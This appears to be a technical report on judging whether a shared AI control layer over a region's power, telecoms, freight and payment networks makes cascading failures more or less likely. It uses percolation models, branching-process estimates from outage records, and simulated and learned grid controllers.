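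Nodes in real layers don't form closed pairs, since the server that controls a substation rarely draws its electricity from that same substation. *Percolation of a general network of networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2013) also solves the model without requiring closed pairs. In that version, two fully dependent networks collapse after the loss of a single node, however many links each node has.

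For the region's star, the effect is nearly as drastic. With closed pairs and q = 0.6, the layer could lose 44% of its nodes and still work. If each linked node instead depends on a randomly chosen node, the equations have no solution with a working layer, even before any damage. Such a solution appears only when the coupling fraction falls to just below one half. Anyone who cites a reassuring threshold from such a model in a proposal should state which assumption the model uses.

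Parandehgheibi and Modiano (2016), in *Robustness of Bidirectional Interdependent Networks*, reached a similar conclusion using a different approach. They compared ways of arranging a fixed number of support links between two networks whose layout is known, and proved that mutual support best withstands deliberate removals. In their model, failures stop after one step when support is mutual, whereas one-way links can form long chains along which failures spread.

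### Tolerance: when a failed partner does less than total damage

In all of these models, a node fails completely when its partner does. In *The "weak" interdependence of infrastructure systems produces mixed percolation transitions* (Liu, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2017), each of the node's links instead survives the partner's failure with probability α, called the tolerance.

The study modelled a star with one hub and three outer networks, all random and equally connected. It varied the average number of links per node, rather than removing nodes, to find the threshold at which each network loses its giant component. Networks with lower thresholds are sturdier.

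| Tolerance α | Outer networks fail below | Hub fails below | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 links per node | 1.49 | Both gradually |
| 0.7 | 2.04 | 2.23 | Hub abruptly, outer networks gradually after a sudden drop |
| 0.6 | 2.48 | 2.48 | All together, abruptly |

The hub is more fragile than the outer networks because its nodes have more partners. A node in an outer network has one partner, in the hub, so its links go through at most one round of damage. A hub node has three partners, and if all three fail, each of its links survives with probability α³, which is 34% at α = 0.7.

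If the hub is down, every outer node has lost its partner. A link survives the damage from the nodes at both its ends with probability α², so an outer network with z links per node keeps zα² links per node. It needs more than one per node to stay connected. The outer threshold is therefore z = 1/α², which is 1.23 at α = 0.9 and 2.04 at α = 0.7.

At α = 0.6 the same calculation gives 2.78. But the hub fails at 2.48, where the outer networks have too few links to survive without it, so they fail at the same moment. Liu and colleagues put the boundaries between these regimes at α = 0.65 and α = 0.83. Between those values, the infrastructures survive the layer's failure, but the layer fails with little warning.

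The region has four outer networks rather than three. At α = 0.9, the fourth raises the hub's threshold from 1.49 to 1.58 but does not change the outer networks' thresholds. With four links per node, the region is well above both the hub and outer thresholds.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the tolerance a system needs depends on how it uses the central layer. If the infrastructures use the layer only as a bridge, a moderate α is enough because they can survive its loss. If the region cannot function without the layer, α has to be high enough to protect the hub, which is the first part to fail. They also concede the model is too simple to represent many real systems. In particular, it gives every infrastructure the same α, whereas, according to the region's record, power can run without the layer for 30 minutes and logistics for two days.

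### Many nodes or a single point

A power grid is a network because electricity has to travel from one node to the next, but it is less clear that an AI layer is one. A fault that splits the grid may black out the smaller part, whereas two data centres cut off from each other may both go on answering requests. It also makes no difference to a substation which server sends its instructions. The giant component is therefore a doubtful test of whether a layer works, and the closed pair of one server and one substation is a worse one.

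Replication, where any of several copies of a service can do the job, fits software better. *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations* (Shao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) models two networks in which a node works as long as at least one of its supports does. As the average number of supports grows, the two networks behave increasingly independently of each other.

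The 2013 framework of Gao and colleagues extends this to more networks. If each linked node has r randomly chosen supports, it loses them all with probability (1 − P)^r, where P is the working share of the network that supports it. In the region's star at q = 0.6, with r supports in both directions, the (illustrative) results are:

| Supports per linked node | Loss of layer nodes at which the layer collapses |
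|---|---|
| 1 | No working layer even without damage |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 60% |

Adding the second copy accounts for most of the shift in the threshold. With two or three copies, the collapse is still abrupt once the threshold is reached. These figures assume that every substation can take instructions from several servers, and that every server that needs electricity can draw it from several substations. Many proposals describe only the first kind of replication.

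Some services need more than one working copy. For example, a database that keeps its copies consistent by majority vote stops when most of them fail. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) models this with a rule that a node works only while it has at least a set number of working suppliers. A proposal for "three copies" could mean that a substation needs any one of them or that it needs two. If half of all servers fail at random, the substation keeps its service with probability 87.5% in the first case and 50% in the second.

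Redundancy can reverse the basic result that adding networks makes the system more fragile. In the model in *Redundant interdependencies boost the robustness of multiplex networks* (Radicchi and Bianconi, 2016), each additional network beyond the second makes the system more robust, because it gives nodes an alternative to the partners they already have. Whether a shared layer reduces the region's fragility or adds to it depends on whether operators keep the old control systems in working order, with the layer as a second support, or retire them to save money and leave the layer as the only one.

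For a real layer with a known list of supports, an assessor can search for the worst case directly instead of using random networks. Parandehgheibi and Modiano ask how few nodes someone would have to remove from one network to stop a given number in the other. They assume that every node has a direct connection to a source that never fails, which suits servers better than substations. Finding the exact answer is impractical for large systems, but repeatedly choosing the node with the fewest remaining supports and removing those supports often comes close. In the region, this method would soon expose a group of substations that all rely on the same two gateways.

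All of this assumes that copies fail independently, but copies of software often don't. Ten servers running the same model behind the same login service are ten nodes on a diagram, but a faulty update or an expired certificate can stop all of them at once. For that kind of failure, the layer is a single node that is either up or down, so there is no threshold to calculate. The risk depends on how often the layer goes down and what still works when it does.

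The earlier models can answer the second question. Take the region at q = 0.6, remove the whole layer, and apply the link rule of Liu and colleagues to the 600 linked nodes in each infrastructure (illustrative):

| Tolerance α | Still working in each infrastructure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.7 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 97% |
| 1 | 98% |

In this calculation, even a mediocre fallback keeps most of the region working. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 saves another 50% of nodes, far more than cutting q from 0.6 to 0.5 would.

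The table probably overstates how well the fallback works, because a long outage hits all the links at once. With α at 0.9, 98% of nodes keep working in nine outages out of ten, but in the tenth every fallback runs out and only 26% do. The average is 91% rather than 97%, but the average is less important, because an operator who planned for a small loss every time would be unprepared for the one outage in ten that stops about three quarters of every infrastructure. For the single-point case, an assessor should therefore report separately the probability that an outage outlasts the fallback and the damage if it does.

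## Measuring how much isolation the layer removes

The hub models start by removing a large share of nodes at once, but most real cascades start with one or two failures. In an isolated infrastructure, these cascades usually die out, partly because few paths lead to other infrastructures. A freight depot that shuts down may delay the depots it supplies, but it cannot trip a power line. A shared layer adds paths between infrastructures, and an assessor can measure how much isolation it removes by counting the failures that cross between them with and without the layer.

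### Couplings that existed before AI

The count is above zero even without the layer, because some infrastructures already depend on each other. Power and telecoms need each other, gas-fired power stations need pipelines, and some pipelines have electric compressors. *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008) reports that, in a model of a grid coupled to a communications network, even moderate coupling considerably amplified the effects of grid faults on communications.

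Even without AI, one failure can spread across several infrastructures. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2004 case in Rome in which a broken pipe flooded a major telecoms site and the water kept its backup generators from starting. Fiumicino airport closed its check-in desks, banks and post offices had delays, and the power distributor ACEA lost remote monitoring and control of its network.

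Stergiopoulos and colleagues cite statistics from media reports in which cascades between sectors were more frequent than expected but seldom reached infrastructures four or five steps away. Most began in energy or in information and communications technology. *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) draws on a database of more than 2,375 serious incidents worldwide. In Europe, fewer sectors drove cascades than many models suggest, and there were hardly any reports of cascades caused by mutual dependence. News media miss small incidents, so the true number is probably higher. Still, failures usually seem to spread outwards from power and telecoms without coming back to them.

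A shared layer could change that pattern because failures can return through it to the infrastructure where they began. It also puts every infrastructure two steps from every other, so the tendency of cascades to fade after a few steps would offer little protection.

### Estimating the propagation rate from outage records

A branching process is the usual model for cascades that start small. Each failure independently causes a random number of failures in the next generation. The average of that number is the propagation rate m, and the cascade dies out if m is below 1.

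Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, estimated m for power lines using 14 years of public records from the Bonneville Power Administration, a grid operator in the northwestern United States. The records cover 10,942 automatic outages on a network of 614 lines. They give the minute each outage began but no reliable account of which outage caused which, so the team grouped the outages by timing. They counted a new cascade when an outage came at least an hour after the previous one, because operators have usually finished responding by then. Within a cascade, they counted a new generation when the gap between outages was more than a minute, because automatic protection acts faster than that.

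The 10,942 outages formed 6,687 cascades, of which 84% stopped at the first generation. Later generations contained 3,031 outages, so each outage had on average 3,031/10,942 = 0.28 successors. Some of these successors were coincidental, since assigning random times to the same outages still gave an average of 0.08.

Outages in later generations also had more successors, which the overall average doesn't show. The first generation contained 7,911 outages, the second 1,347, the third 497 and the fourth 272. Outages therefore had an average of 0.17 successors in the first generation, 0.37 in the second and 0.55 in the third. From the sixth generation on, the figure was between 0.7 and 1. The increase probably occurred both because earlier outages had weakened the grid and because the cascades that lasted this long had begun in bad conditions.

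A single value of m therefore understates the risk of long cascades. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found that the probability of a cascade with k generations falls roughly as 1/k³. On that curve, about one cascade in 200 has ten generations or more, and one in 27 during storms. If m stayed at 0.28 in every generation, fewer than one in 80,000 would last that long.

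So for the example region, m = 0.7 is high for an average disturbance but about right for a cascade that has already lasted several generations. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) fits a curve to real line outages, which implies that roughly 0.5% of disturbances reach 20 nodes, compared with 1.9% in the example region. Still, m = 0.7 seems better for judging whether a layer makes very large cascades possible, because those cascades depend on the later generations.

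Weather matters more than the season or the time of day. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, split the Bonneville records and found an m of 0.55 for cascades involving weather and 0.13 for the rest. The split exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a single weather-related outage put a cascade in the weather group, and long cascades have more chances to include one.

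Simulations can give much higher values of m. In *Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (2026), simulated winds took out 1.32 lines on average, and overloads then took out another 8.58. Counted the same way as the Bonneville outages, that is an m of 0.87. The networks differ, so the higher value doesn't show the simulation is wrong, but an assessor should ask whether a proposal's m comes from records or a simulation.

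*Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) also applies a branching process to nine years of outages on about 200 lines, and *Branching process based cascading failure probability analysis for a regional power grid* applies one to 14 years of records from a Chinese grid. All of these estimates concern power lines. For freight, payments or phone networks, the operators would have to collect comparable data. Dobson calculates that about 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate the probability of a large one to within a factor of 1.5. Collecting that many would take about two years at Bonneville, which has 478 cascades a year, and a century for an infrastructure in the example region with ten disturbances a year.

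### Adding a hub

When there are several types of failure, a multi-type branching process replaces the single m with a matrix that gives the average number of failures of every type that each type causes. Its largest eigenvalue is the growth factor, λ, by which the cascade eventually grows or shrinks in each generation. Cascades stay limited as long as λ is below 1.

In *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, Qi, Ju and Sun (2014) measured how failures spread in simulated cascades on a standard test grid. Counting only line outages, they found a propagation rate of 0.45. When they also counted lost load and isolated nodes, they got 0.64 from a simple ratio of later failures to all failures. They concluded that counting only one type of failure underestimates the spread.

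Qi and colleagues' matrices suggest a different reading. In the matrix for line outages and lost load, a line outage caused 0.42 units of lost load on average, but a unit of lost load caused only 0.0018 line outages. The growth factor of that matrix is still about 0.45. Qi and colleagues trust the simple ratio more because it doesn't assume a particular probability distribution. For long-run growth, the matrix seems the better guide because growth increases only if the added failures cause more of the original ones, and lost load adds to the count but almost never causes line outages.

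Qi and colleagues also suggest using the method on links between power and other infrastructures, such as gas, water and communications. The following calculation applies the method to a shared layer, as an illustration and not a published result.

Suppose that one failure in an infrastructure causes on average m further failures there and a failures in the layer. One failure in the layer causes b failures in each of n infrastructures, and none directly in the layer itself. If generation t has x(t) failures in the infrastructures and y(t) in the layer, then

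x(t+1) = m·x(t) + nb·y(t)

y(t+1) = a·x(t)

Once both numbers change by the same factor λ in each generation, the second equation gives y(t) = a·x(t)/λ. Putting this into the first and multiplying by λ gives

λ² − mλ − nab = 0

λ = [m + √(m² + 4nab)]/2

This is greater than 1 exactly when nab is greater than 1 − m. Beyond that point, cascades can grow without limit.

The product ab is the average number of failures that one failure causes in each infrastructure through the layer. In the region, m is 0.7, so nab has to stay below 0.3. The limit on ab is therefore inversely proportional to the number of infrastructures the layer joins. It is 0.3 for a layer that serves one infrastructure and 0.075 for a layer that serves four, because each failure in the layer can then cause failures in all four.

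Cascades get longer well before the limit. One failure leads on average to 1/(1 − m − nab) infrastructure failures in total, counting itself. For the region (illustrative):

| ab | Growth factor λ | Average infrastructure failures per initial failure | Of these, outside the infrastructure where the cascade began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 0.82 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 10 | 5 |
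| 0.07 | 0.98 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.075 | 1.00 | Limited only by the size of the region | Limited only by the size of the region |

The last column directly measures lost isolation. When ab is 0.05, which is still within the limit, half of all failures occur in infrastructures that the cascade would not have reached without the layer.

The zero in the first row is too optimistic because it leaves out the couplings that existed before AI. If each failure already causes c failures in other infrastructures independently of the layer, c must be added to m. With c = 0.1, the limit on ab falls from 0.075 to 0.05. An assessor who left out the older couplings would wrongly judge a layer with an ab of 0.06 to be safe.

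The limit on ab also changes with conditions. If all four infrastructures had Bonneville's average m of 0.28, ab could be as high as 0.18. With the weather-related m of 0.55, the limit would fall to 0.11, so a layer that is usually safe may be unsafe in a storm.

Outage records are unlikely to give a and b directly. Qi and colleagues needed about 1,400 simulated cascades to estimate propagation for lines alone and at least 5,500 for two types of failure, so an assessor will mostly have to work from the dependency record. Suppose that, in each infrastructure, 60% of the layer's servers each support one node, and the fallback fails one time in ten. Then b is 0.06. If a is also 0.06, the average cascade grows only from 3.3 failures to 3.5.

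Suppose instead that one gateway controls 50 nodes in each infrastructure, with the same fallback. Then b is 5, and a has to stay below 0.015, so no more than about one infrastructure failure in 67 may take down a gateway. This limit is the same whether the 50 fallbacks fail separately or all at once, because λ depends only on averages.

If the layer has its own power and data links, a is close to zero and λ stays at 0.7 whatever b is. Losing one such gateway would still cause an average of 4 × 5/0.3 ≈ 67 failures, but the cascade would die out.

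### Size, capacity, repair and shared causes

The method assumes that the network never runs out of nodes. *Influence of Clustering on Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems* (2017) treats a cascading failure as a process that never dies out, which is strictly possible only in an infinite network. In the region, a cascade with λ above 1 stops when it has too few working nodes left to reach. Many cascades will stop long before that by chance, especially if λ is only slightly above 1. This shortage of nodes also affects the estimate of m. *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure* (Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki, 2010) modifies the standard estimator to allow for it.

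The branching approximation also assumes that the branches of a cascade stay separate. Brummitt and colleagues found that this approximation of their load-shedding model agreed well with simulations even on real grids, which have few short loops. Branches are most likely to meet at a hub. If two substations fail and both take down the same gateway, the approximation counts the gateway twice and overstates the cascade's growth.

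Treating m as constant leaves out capacity limits. A line close to its limit is more likely to trip when a neighbour fails. In the Bonneville data, m was 0.36 during the late afternoon peak and 0.25 at other times. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) makes the probability of each further outage depend on the line's current loading, and operators can fit that relationship to their outage records. Without such a model, an assessor should at least estimate m separately for peak hours.

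Repair is missing too. Quick repairs stop a cascade early, but a component that stays broken keeps endangering whatever depends on it. In *Thresholds and Complex Dynamics of Interdependent Cascading Infrastructure Systems*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2014) modelled two coupled networks in which a failed component can bring down its partner at any time until someone repairs it. Whether the networks return to full working order depends on the coupling divided by the repair rate. In one set of runs, a failed component had a 0.05% chance per time step of bringing down its partner and a 0.1% chance of being repaired. By their formula, this coupling halves the propagation that the networks can withstand. They also found that a network with no random failures of its own still had large cascades when its partner did, so an operator with a clean outage record could be exposed.

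The timing method can also count failures with a shared cause as propagation. If a storm brings down two lines 20 minutes apart, the second counts as a successor of the first. Dobson and colleagues found that lines failed at a rate of 8.1 times a year during storms and 1.1 times a year otherwise, so some of the weather-related m of 0.55 is probably separate storm damage. Some initial failures were linked too, since about 8% of cascades began with two outages at once and independent failures would have produced at most 0.2%. The same error could affect an estimate of a. If storms tend to damage the grid and the layer's data links together, it will look as though grid failures bring down the layer, and giving the layer its own power supply will help less than the calculation predicts.

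## Estimating the cascades that coordinated control stops

The branching calculation shows what a shared layer adds to a cascade, but it leaves out the failures the layer prevents. Preventing those failures would lower the propagation rate m. The best evidence on this comes from simulated power grids with a control centre, especially the experiment in which Korkali and colleagues coupled the Polish grid to a communications network.

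### The Polish grid experiment

The model grid has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. The communications network is a copy of the grid with 10% of its links rewired. Each grid node has a link to its counterpart in the communications network with probability q. The control centre is at the communications node that lies on the largest number of shortest paths between other nodes.

Each run starts with the random failure of 5% of the grid's nodes, or about 119. The simulation then repeats four steps:

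1. If the grid has split into islands, balance supply and demand in each one. Generators can adjust by up to 5% of their rating, and if that is not enough, local protection cuts load or trips generators.
2. Recalculate the flow on every line.
3. Let the control centre collect readings from the nodes it can reach and send back instructions.
4. Disconnect the most overloaded line.

A run ends when no line is overloaded or after 30 simulated minutes. The score is the share of 1,000 runs in which the grid still serves at least half of the original demand.

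Step 1 needs no communications network, because local equipment responds to the grid's frequency, which shows whether supply matches demand. But frequency doesn't show which line is overloaded, and this is where the control centre helps. Once every simulated minute, it looks for the smallest cut in load that removes the overloads. In simplified form, the problem is to

minimise Σsᵢ + 100·Σoⱼ

subject to

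|fⱼ + Δfⱼ| ≤ cⱼ + oⱼ and oⱼ ≥ 0 for every line j that the centre can measure,

0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ dᵢ and 0 ≤ rᵢ ≤ gᵢ at every node i that it can reach,

sᵢ = rᵢ = 0 at every other node.

Here sᵢ is the load shed at node i, out of a current load dᵢ, and rᵢ is the reduction in generation there, out of a current output gᵢ. For line j, fⱼ is the measured flow, cⱼ is the limit, oⱼ is the remaining overload, and Δfⱼ is the change in flow that the cuts produce, calculated from the power-flow equations. With the factor of 100, the centre will shed up to 100 megawatts to remove one megawatt of overload, though the results barely depended on this number.

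For example, suppose two lines with a limit of 60 megawatts each carry 50 megawatts to a town that uses 100. One line trips. The other now has to carry all 100, so it trips too and the town goes dark. If the control centre acts first, it sheds 40 megawatts and the town keeps 60. (The numbers are illustrative.)

The experiment compares three designs, which differ in how failures pass between the two networks:

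| Design | When a communications node fails | What happens to its grid node | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Never as a result of a power failure, because it has reliable backup power | Not applicable | More robust |
| Intermediate | With a probability equal to the share of local load lost | Keeps running on local controls | More robust, but less so than the ideal design |
| Vulnerable | When the local power supply fails | Its generators and loads shut down at once | Less robust |

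At q = 0, all three designs behave like a grid without central control. The first two designs did best at q = 1, and the third did best at q = 0, as the topological model did. None did best with partial coupling, unlike the two neighbouring grids in the sandpile model. Korkali and colleagues also rearranged the grid into four other layouts, including a lattice and a random network, and full coupling in the intermediate design made all four more robust.

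In the ideal design, a link carries only readings and instructions. Each extra link gives the control centre another place to detect an overload or shed load, so more coupling helps as long as the centre chooses well.

The intermediate design allows a cascade to weaken the controller. A node that loses half its load has a 50% chance of losing its communications, which may also cut other nodes off from the control centre. But a grid node without communications keeps operating under local control, so at worst the grid does about as well as it would without a control centre.

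In the vulnerable design, the failure can spread back to the grid. A substation that has shed half its load may lose its communications node, which shuts down the other half. Power flows then shift again, and more lines may overload. The topological model includes the same feedback but not the benefits of control.

In a supplement to their preprint, Korkali and colleagues found that coupling in the third design only slightly reduced the average share of load served, but did more harm to the chance of serving at least half.

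In their review, Valdez and colleagues likewise trace the disagreement with topological models to whether a power station stops when its control unit fails. Korkali and colleagues call the vulnerable design extreme and unrealistic, but Valdez and colleagues note that control system failures often played a crucial role in real blackouts.

An assessor can use the dependency record to judge which design a proposal resembles. In the example region, power runs for 30 minutes without the layer before service gets worse, so the region resembles the intermediate design for short outages. But if equipment shuts down after 30 minutes without a signal from the layer, the region has the vulnerable design with a delay.

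The experiment indicates the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. Losing 119 nodes at once is closer to hurricane damage than to an ordinary disturbance. The control centre can also act before each line trips, and it plans with the same simplified equations that drive the simulated grid, so its predictions are more accurate than they would be in practice.

### Keeping the controller's own power on

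The optimisation in the Polish experiment treats every megawatt of load alike, so the control centre may cut the supply to its own communications nodes. An earlier study by Parandehgheibi and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Their random grids and communications networks had 500 nodes each, with an average of four links per node, as in the example region. Every line could carry 1.2 times its normal flow. A power node failed when it lost its communications, as in the vulnerable design.

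The first method tested was ordinary load shedding, in which the controller makes the smallest change in power that keeps every line within its limit. It prevented overloads within the grid, but failures still passed back and forth between the power and communications networks, and the system could not survive an initial loss of more than about 10%. Some of the loads it cut supplied communications nodes that controlled generators, so those generators failed too.

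The proposed alternative is a two-phase policy. The first phase removes the nodes that no choice of power flows can save, because they have lost either their path to a generator or control centre or their support from the other network. It repeats this until no such nodes remain.

The second phase sheds as little load as possible while keeping every remaining line within its limit and every remaining communications node supplied with power. If such a solution exists, no further nodes fail and the cascade ends in one step. The policy served almost as much load as the same control would in a grid that did not depend on communications.

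This suggests that even the vulnerable design can work if the controller protects its own supply. The lack of such a rule may also explain part of the harm from coupling in the Polish experiment, although nobody seems to have tested this by adding the rule there.

The policy is easy to carry out in these simulations because the communications network uses only 0.01% of the total load. As that share rose, the grid served less of its demand. An AI layer needs data centres as well as routers, so it may take a larger share and leave less power for other customers. If the grid cannot supply all the remaining communications nodes, the second phase has no solution, and Parandehgheibi and colleagues count the served load as zero. A practical version would have to decide which parts of the layer to stop supplying first.

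They also tested two kinds of redundancy. Giving each communications node more sources of electricity helped considerably. Giving each power node more communications nodes helped less, because the policy already keeps the surviving communications nodes running. These averages come from 30 random networks and leave out any that failed completely in the first phase, so they make the outcomes look somewhat better than they were. Still, they suggest that a region with this kind of policy should buy second power supplies for its phone masts before second data links for its substations.

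*Modeling the Impact of Communication Loss on the Power Grid* (Parandehgheibi, Turitsyn and Modiano, 2015) dropped the assumption that a power node fails when it loses communications. The model used data from the Italian grid, with 310 nodes, 113 generators and 97 loads. Nodes without communications ran on local controls, and the control centre could isolate an area that these controls failed to stabilise.

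In one scenario where ten power nodes failed, the grid had to shed 6% of its load with full communications and 23% with partial communications. This scenario is probably not typical. When local controls could stabilise every area that had lost contact, the grid served nearly as much load as with full communications. The large losses occurred when at least one area was unstable. Losing contact with a connected block of nodes also did more harm than losing contact with the same number of scattered nodes, because a block can contain more generation and load.

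The benefit of central control therefore comes mostly from a minority of severe events, and a supplier's trial during a quiet year would reveal little of it. The benefit also depends on what the disconnected equipment does. The study compared keeping the last setting with shutting down everything in the area. Keeping the last setting usually served more load, by 7% on average. In the other cases, shutting down served 8% more on average, because the area's lines could still carry power elsewhere. These cases became more common as the damage got worse, so a fallback that operators chose for everyday faults may be the wrong one in a crisis.

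### Learned controllers

The control centres described so far solve equations written by engineers. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones score highest. An AI layer might work more like these controllers, but they are small neural networks built for one task, and each was tested only on a power grid.

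Sami, Biswas and Naeini (2026), in *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems*, trained a controller to stop cascades by disconnecting lines, which can steer current away from other lines that are close to their limits. They generated 500 cascades on each of three standard test grids, each starting with two random line failures, and used 400 for training and 100 for testing. After each failure, the controller could disconnect one line or do nothing.

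Compared with no control, the best version achieved these reductions:

| Test grid | Reduction in lines lost, counting those the controller opened | Reduction in load lost |
|---|---|---|
| 39 nodes, 46 lines | 16% | 28% |
| 57 nodes, 80 lines | 21% | 25% |
| 118 nodes, 186 lines | 15% | 5% |

The gain in load served was much smaller on the largest grid. Three grids are too few to establish a trend, but real grids have thousands of nodes, so the 28% may not carry over to them. Sami and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between saving lines and saving load may be harder in larger systems.

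On the smallest grid, two simpler controllers both did worse than no control. Opening lines at random increased the number of lines lost by 25%. A more sensible-looking rule, which always opened the line whose removal would shift the least current on to others, increased lines lost by 33% and load lost by 5%. So a controller can make a cascade worse even when its readings are correct and it follows its rule exactly.

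Part of the remedy is to let the controller take no action. In *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) start training from a policy that resembles an uncontrolled grid and apply a small penalty for each intervention, so the controller has to learn that an action is worth taking. They found that disconnecting lines can reduce the risk of a cascade, and that usually only a small subset of lines is worth disconnecting.

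Learned controllers also need a comparison with simple fixed rules. Meng, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation*, trained a controller to set the output of every generator while a grid suffers up to three successive shocks, such as an earthquake and its aftershocks. Over 1,000 test episodes per grid, the shares in which the grid survived were:

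| Controller | 14-node grid | 118-node grid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Every generator at half power | 85.6% | 97.0% |
| Every generator at full power | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| Random output | 52.0% | 51.7% |

On the larger grid, the learned controller beat the half-power rule by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 episodes each. Meng and colleagues report that most of the controller's actions were similar, so it may have learned something close to a fixed setting. Its one real advantage is that it did well on both grids, while the best fixed rule on one was worse on the other. A supplier who quotes a 97.8% success rate should still have to report what a fixed rule achieves on the same grid.

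None of these studies tests a controller in conditions very different from its training. For example, Sami and colleagues drew their training and test cascades from the same simulator in the same way. Larger AI models might cope better with unfamiliar failures, but these results can't show whether they would.

### Time, distance and local alternatives

How much a controller can do also depends on how quickly a cascade moves. Zhou and colleagues cite outage data in which successive waves of failures were typically 10 to 20 minutes apart, which leaves time for software to respond and perhaps for a person to approve its advice. A cascade can end much faster. In the North American blackout of 2003, the final collapse took less than five minutes, according to Parandehgheibi and colleagues. If a proposal requires a ten-minute approval, an assessor should assume the layer can stop cascades only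 in their early, slow phase.

Some engineers doubt that a central controller is the right design. Al-Rousan, Wang and Lin (2025), in *Modular Control of Discrete Event System*, give two reasons. First, a central controller needs far more computation. If each line, generator and load can be in two states, a grid with 30 components has 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible states, whereas a controller responsible for five components has to consider only 32. Second, messages to and from a distant centre may arrive late or not at all. Al-Rousan and colleagues instead propose substation controllers that exchange information only with direct neighbours and shed load locally. Their simulations on grids of 30, 118 and 300 nodes support the approach.

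The first reason seems weaker for an AI layer, because a trained model does most of its computation in advance. The second still applies, since the event that starts a cascade may also damage the data links. Control may also need fewer links than a fully connected layer has. In simulations of the Italian high-voltage grid, *Multilayer control of synchronization and cascading failures in power grids* (2023) identified 24 nodes where a fault could start a cascade. A control network with random links between only about 4% of node pairs was effective against these faults. An assessor should therefore compare the proposal with local or sparse control as well as with no control.

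### How much to credit in the example region

Suppose the layer lowers m in the region's power grid from 0.7 to 0.65. An average disturbance would then cause 2.9 failures instead of 3.3, a reduction of 14%. Sami and colleagues found about the same reduction in lines lost on the largest grid they tested, but the comparison is rough because the cascades in their tests were far larger relative to the grid than most real ones.

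The effect is greater on large cascades than on the average. With the Poisson assumption used for the region, the share of disturbances that reach 20 nodes falls from 1.9% to 1.1%. The grid would have a large cascade about once every nine years instead of once every five. A small reduction in m has this effect because a long cascade needs many generations of failures, and the reduction applies to each generation.

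For the region as a whole, the result depends on how many infrastructures benefit (illustrative):

| Where the layer lowers m to 0.65 | Large cascades in the region per year |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.8 |
| Power only | 0.7 |
| All four infrastructures | 0.4 |

Only the second row has much evidence behind it. There seems to be no published version of the Polish experiment with three or more infrastructures, or one in which a learned controller runs a grid and a second infrastructure together. Work on power and communications continues. For example, *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) models components that can run at reduced capacity as well as fail. But a proposal that claims what the third row describes would need its own evidence for freight, payments and phone networks.

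Even in the third row, new links through the layer could cancel the gain. In the branching calculation, if the layer lowers m by 0.05 everywhere but adds 0.05 to nab, the average cascade stays the same size. With four infrastructures, that happens when ab reaches 0.0125, a sixth of the limit of 0.075.

The second row probably gives the shared layer too much credit as well. Most of these simulations compare a controller against no central control, but real grids already have control rooms. Korkali and colleagues note that wide-area emergency control still relies mostly on human operators, though automated schemes are becoming more common. If the region's m of 0.7 came from outage records, it would already include the effect of the operators' work. An AI controller serving only the grid could achieve much of the remaining improvement without connecting the grid to banks or freight terminals.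 The shared layer should get credit only for improvement beyond what four good separate controllers would achieve.

The two-phase policy is the best evidence that a shared layer helps, because the controller has to know which loads keep the communications network running. A grid operator without that information might cut power to the phone masts that carry its commands. However, the phone company could simply give the operator a list of critical sites and update it every month. The case for a shared layer is stronger when these priorities change within minutes, for instance as batteries run down at different masts.

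Running several infrastructures together also makes the control objective harder to define. In the Polish experiment, the control centre minimises lost megawatts, so every term in the formula has the same unit. A layer over the whole region would have to weigh a megawatt of lost load against a delayed truck or a blocked payment. There is no neutral way to convert between them, and a controller that optimises perfectly with bad weights could protect one infrastructure at the expense of another. The people responsible for each service should agree on the weights before a crisis.

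The experiment also assumes that all readings are true. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) points out that false readings can corrupt the software that estimates the state of a grid. The optimiser would then calculate the best response to a situation that does not exist. The formula has no term for false readings or for the controller's own errors, so the simulated benefit is closer to an upper estimate than a forecast.

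An assessor can narrow the estimate by asking the supplier to repeat the tests on a model of the actual region, with delayed messages, missing nodes and some false readings. The tests should also apply the existing control rooms' procedures, a simple fixed rule and separate controllers for each infrastructure to the same simulated cascades. The shared layer's estimated benefit is the difference between its results and those of the best alternative.

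## Estimating the effect of moving load between infrastructures

The controllers described so far mostly relieve an overload by cutting demand or disconnecting lines. A shared layer might also move the load to another infrastructure with spare capacity. Whether this makes large failures rarer depends partly on how many links carry load between the two infrastructures. Brummitt and colleagues tested the effect of the number of links with a sandpile model.

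### Two coupled sandpiles

In the sandpile model of Brummitt and colleagues, a node topples when it holds as many grains of load as it has links, and then sends one grain along each link. For example, a node with three links topples when it holds three grains. A toppled node keeps working and can fill up again, so the model describes temporary overloads better than broken equipment.

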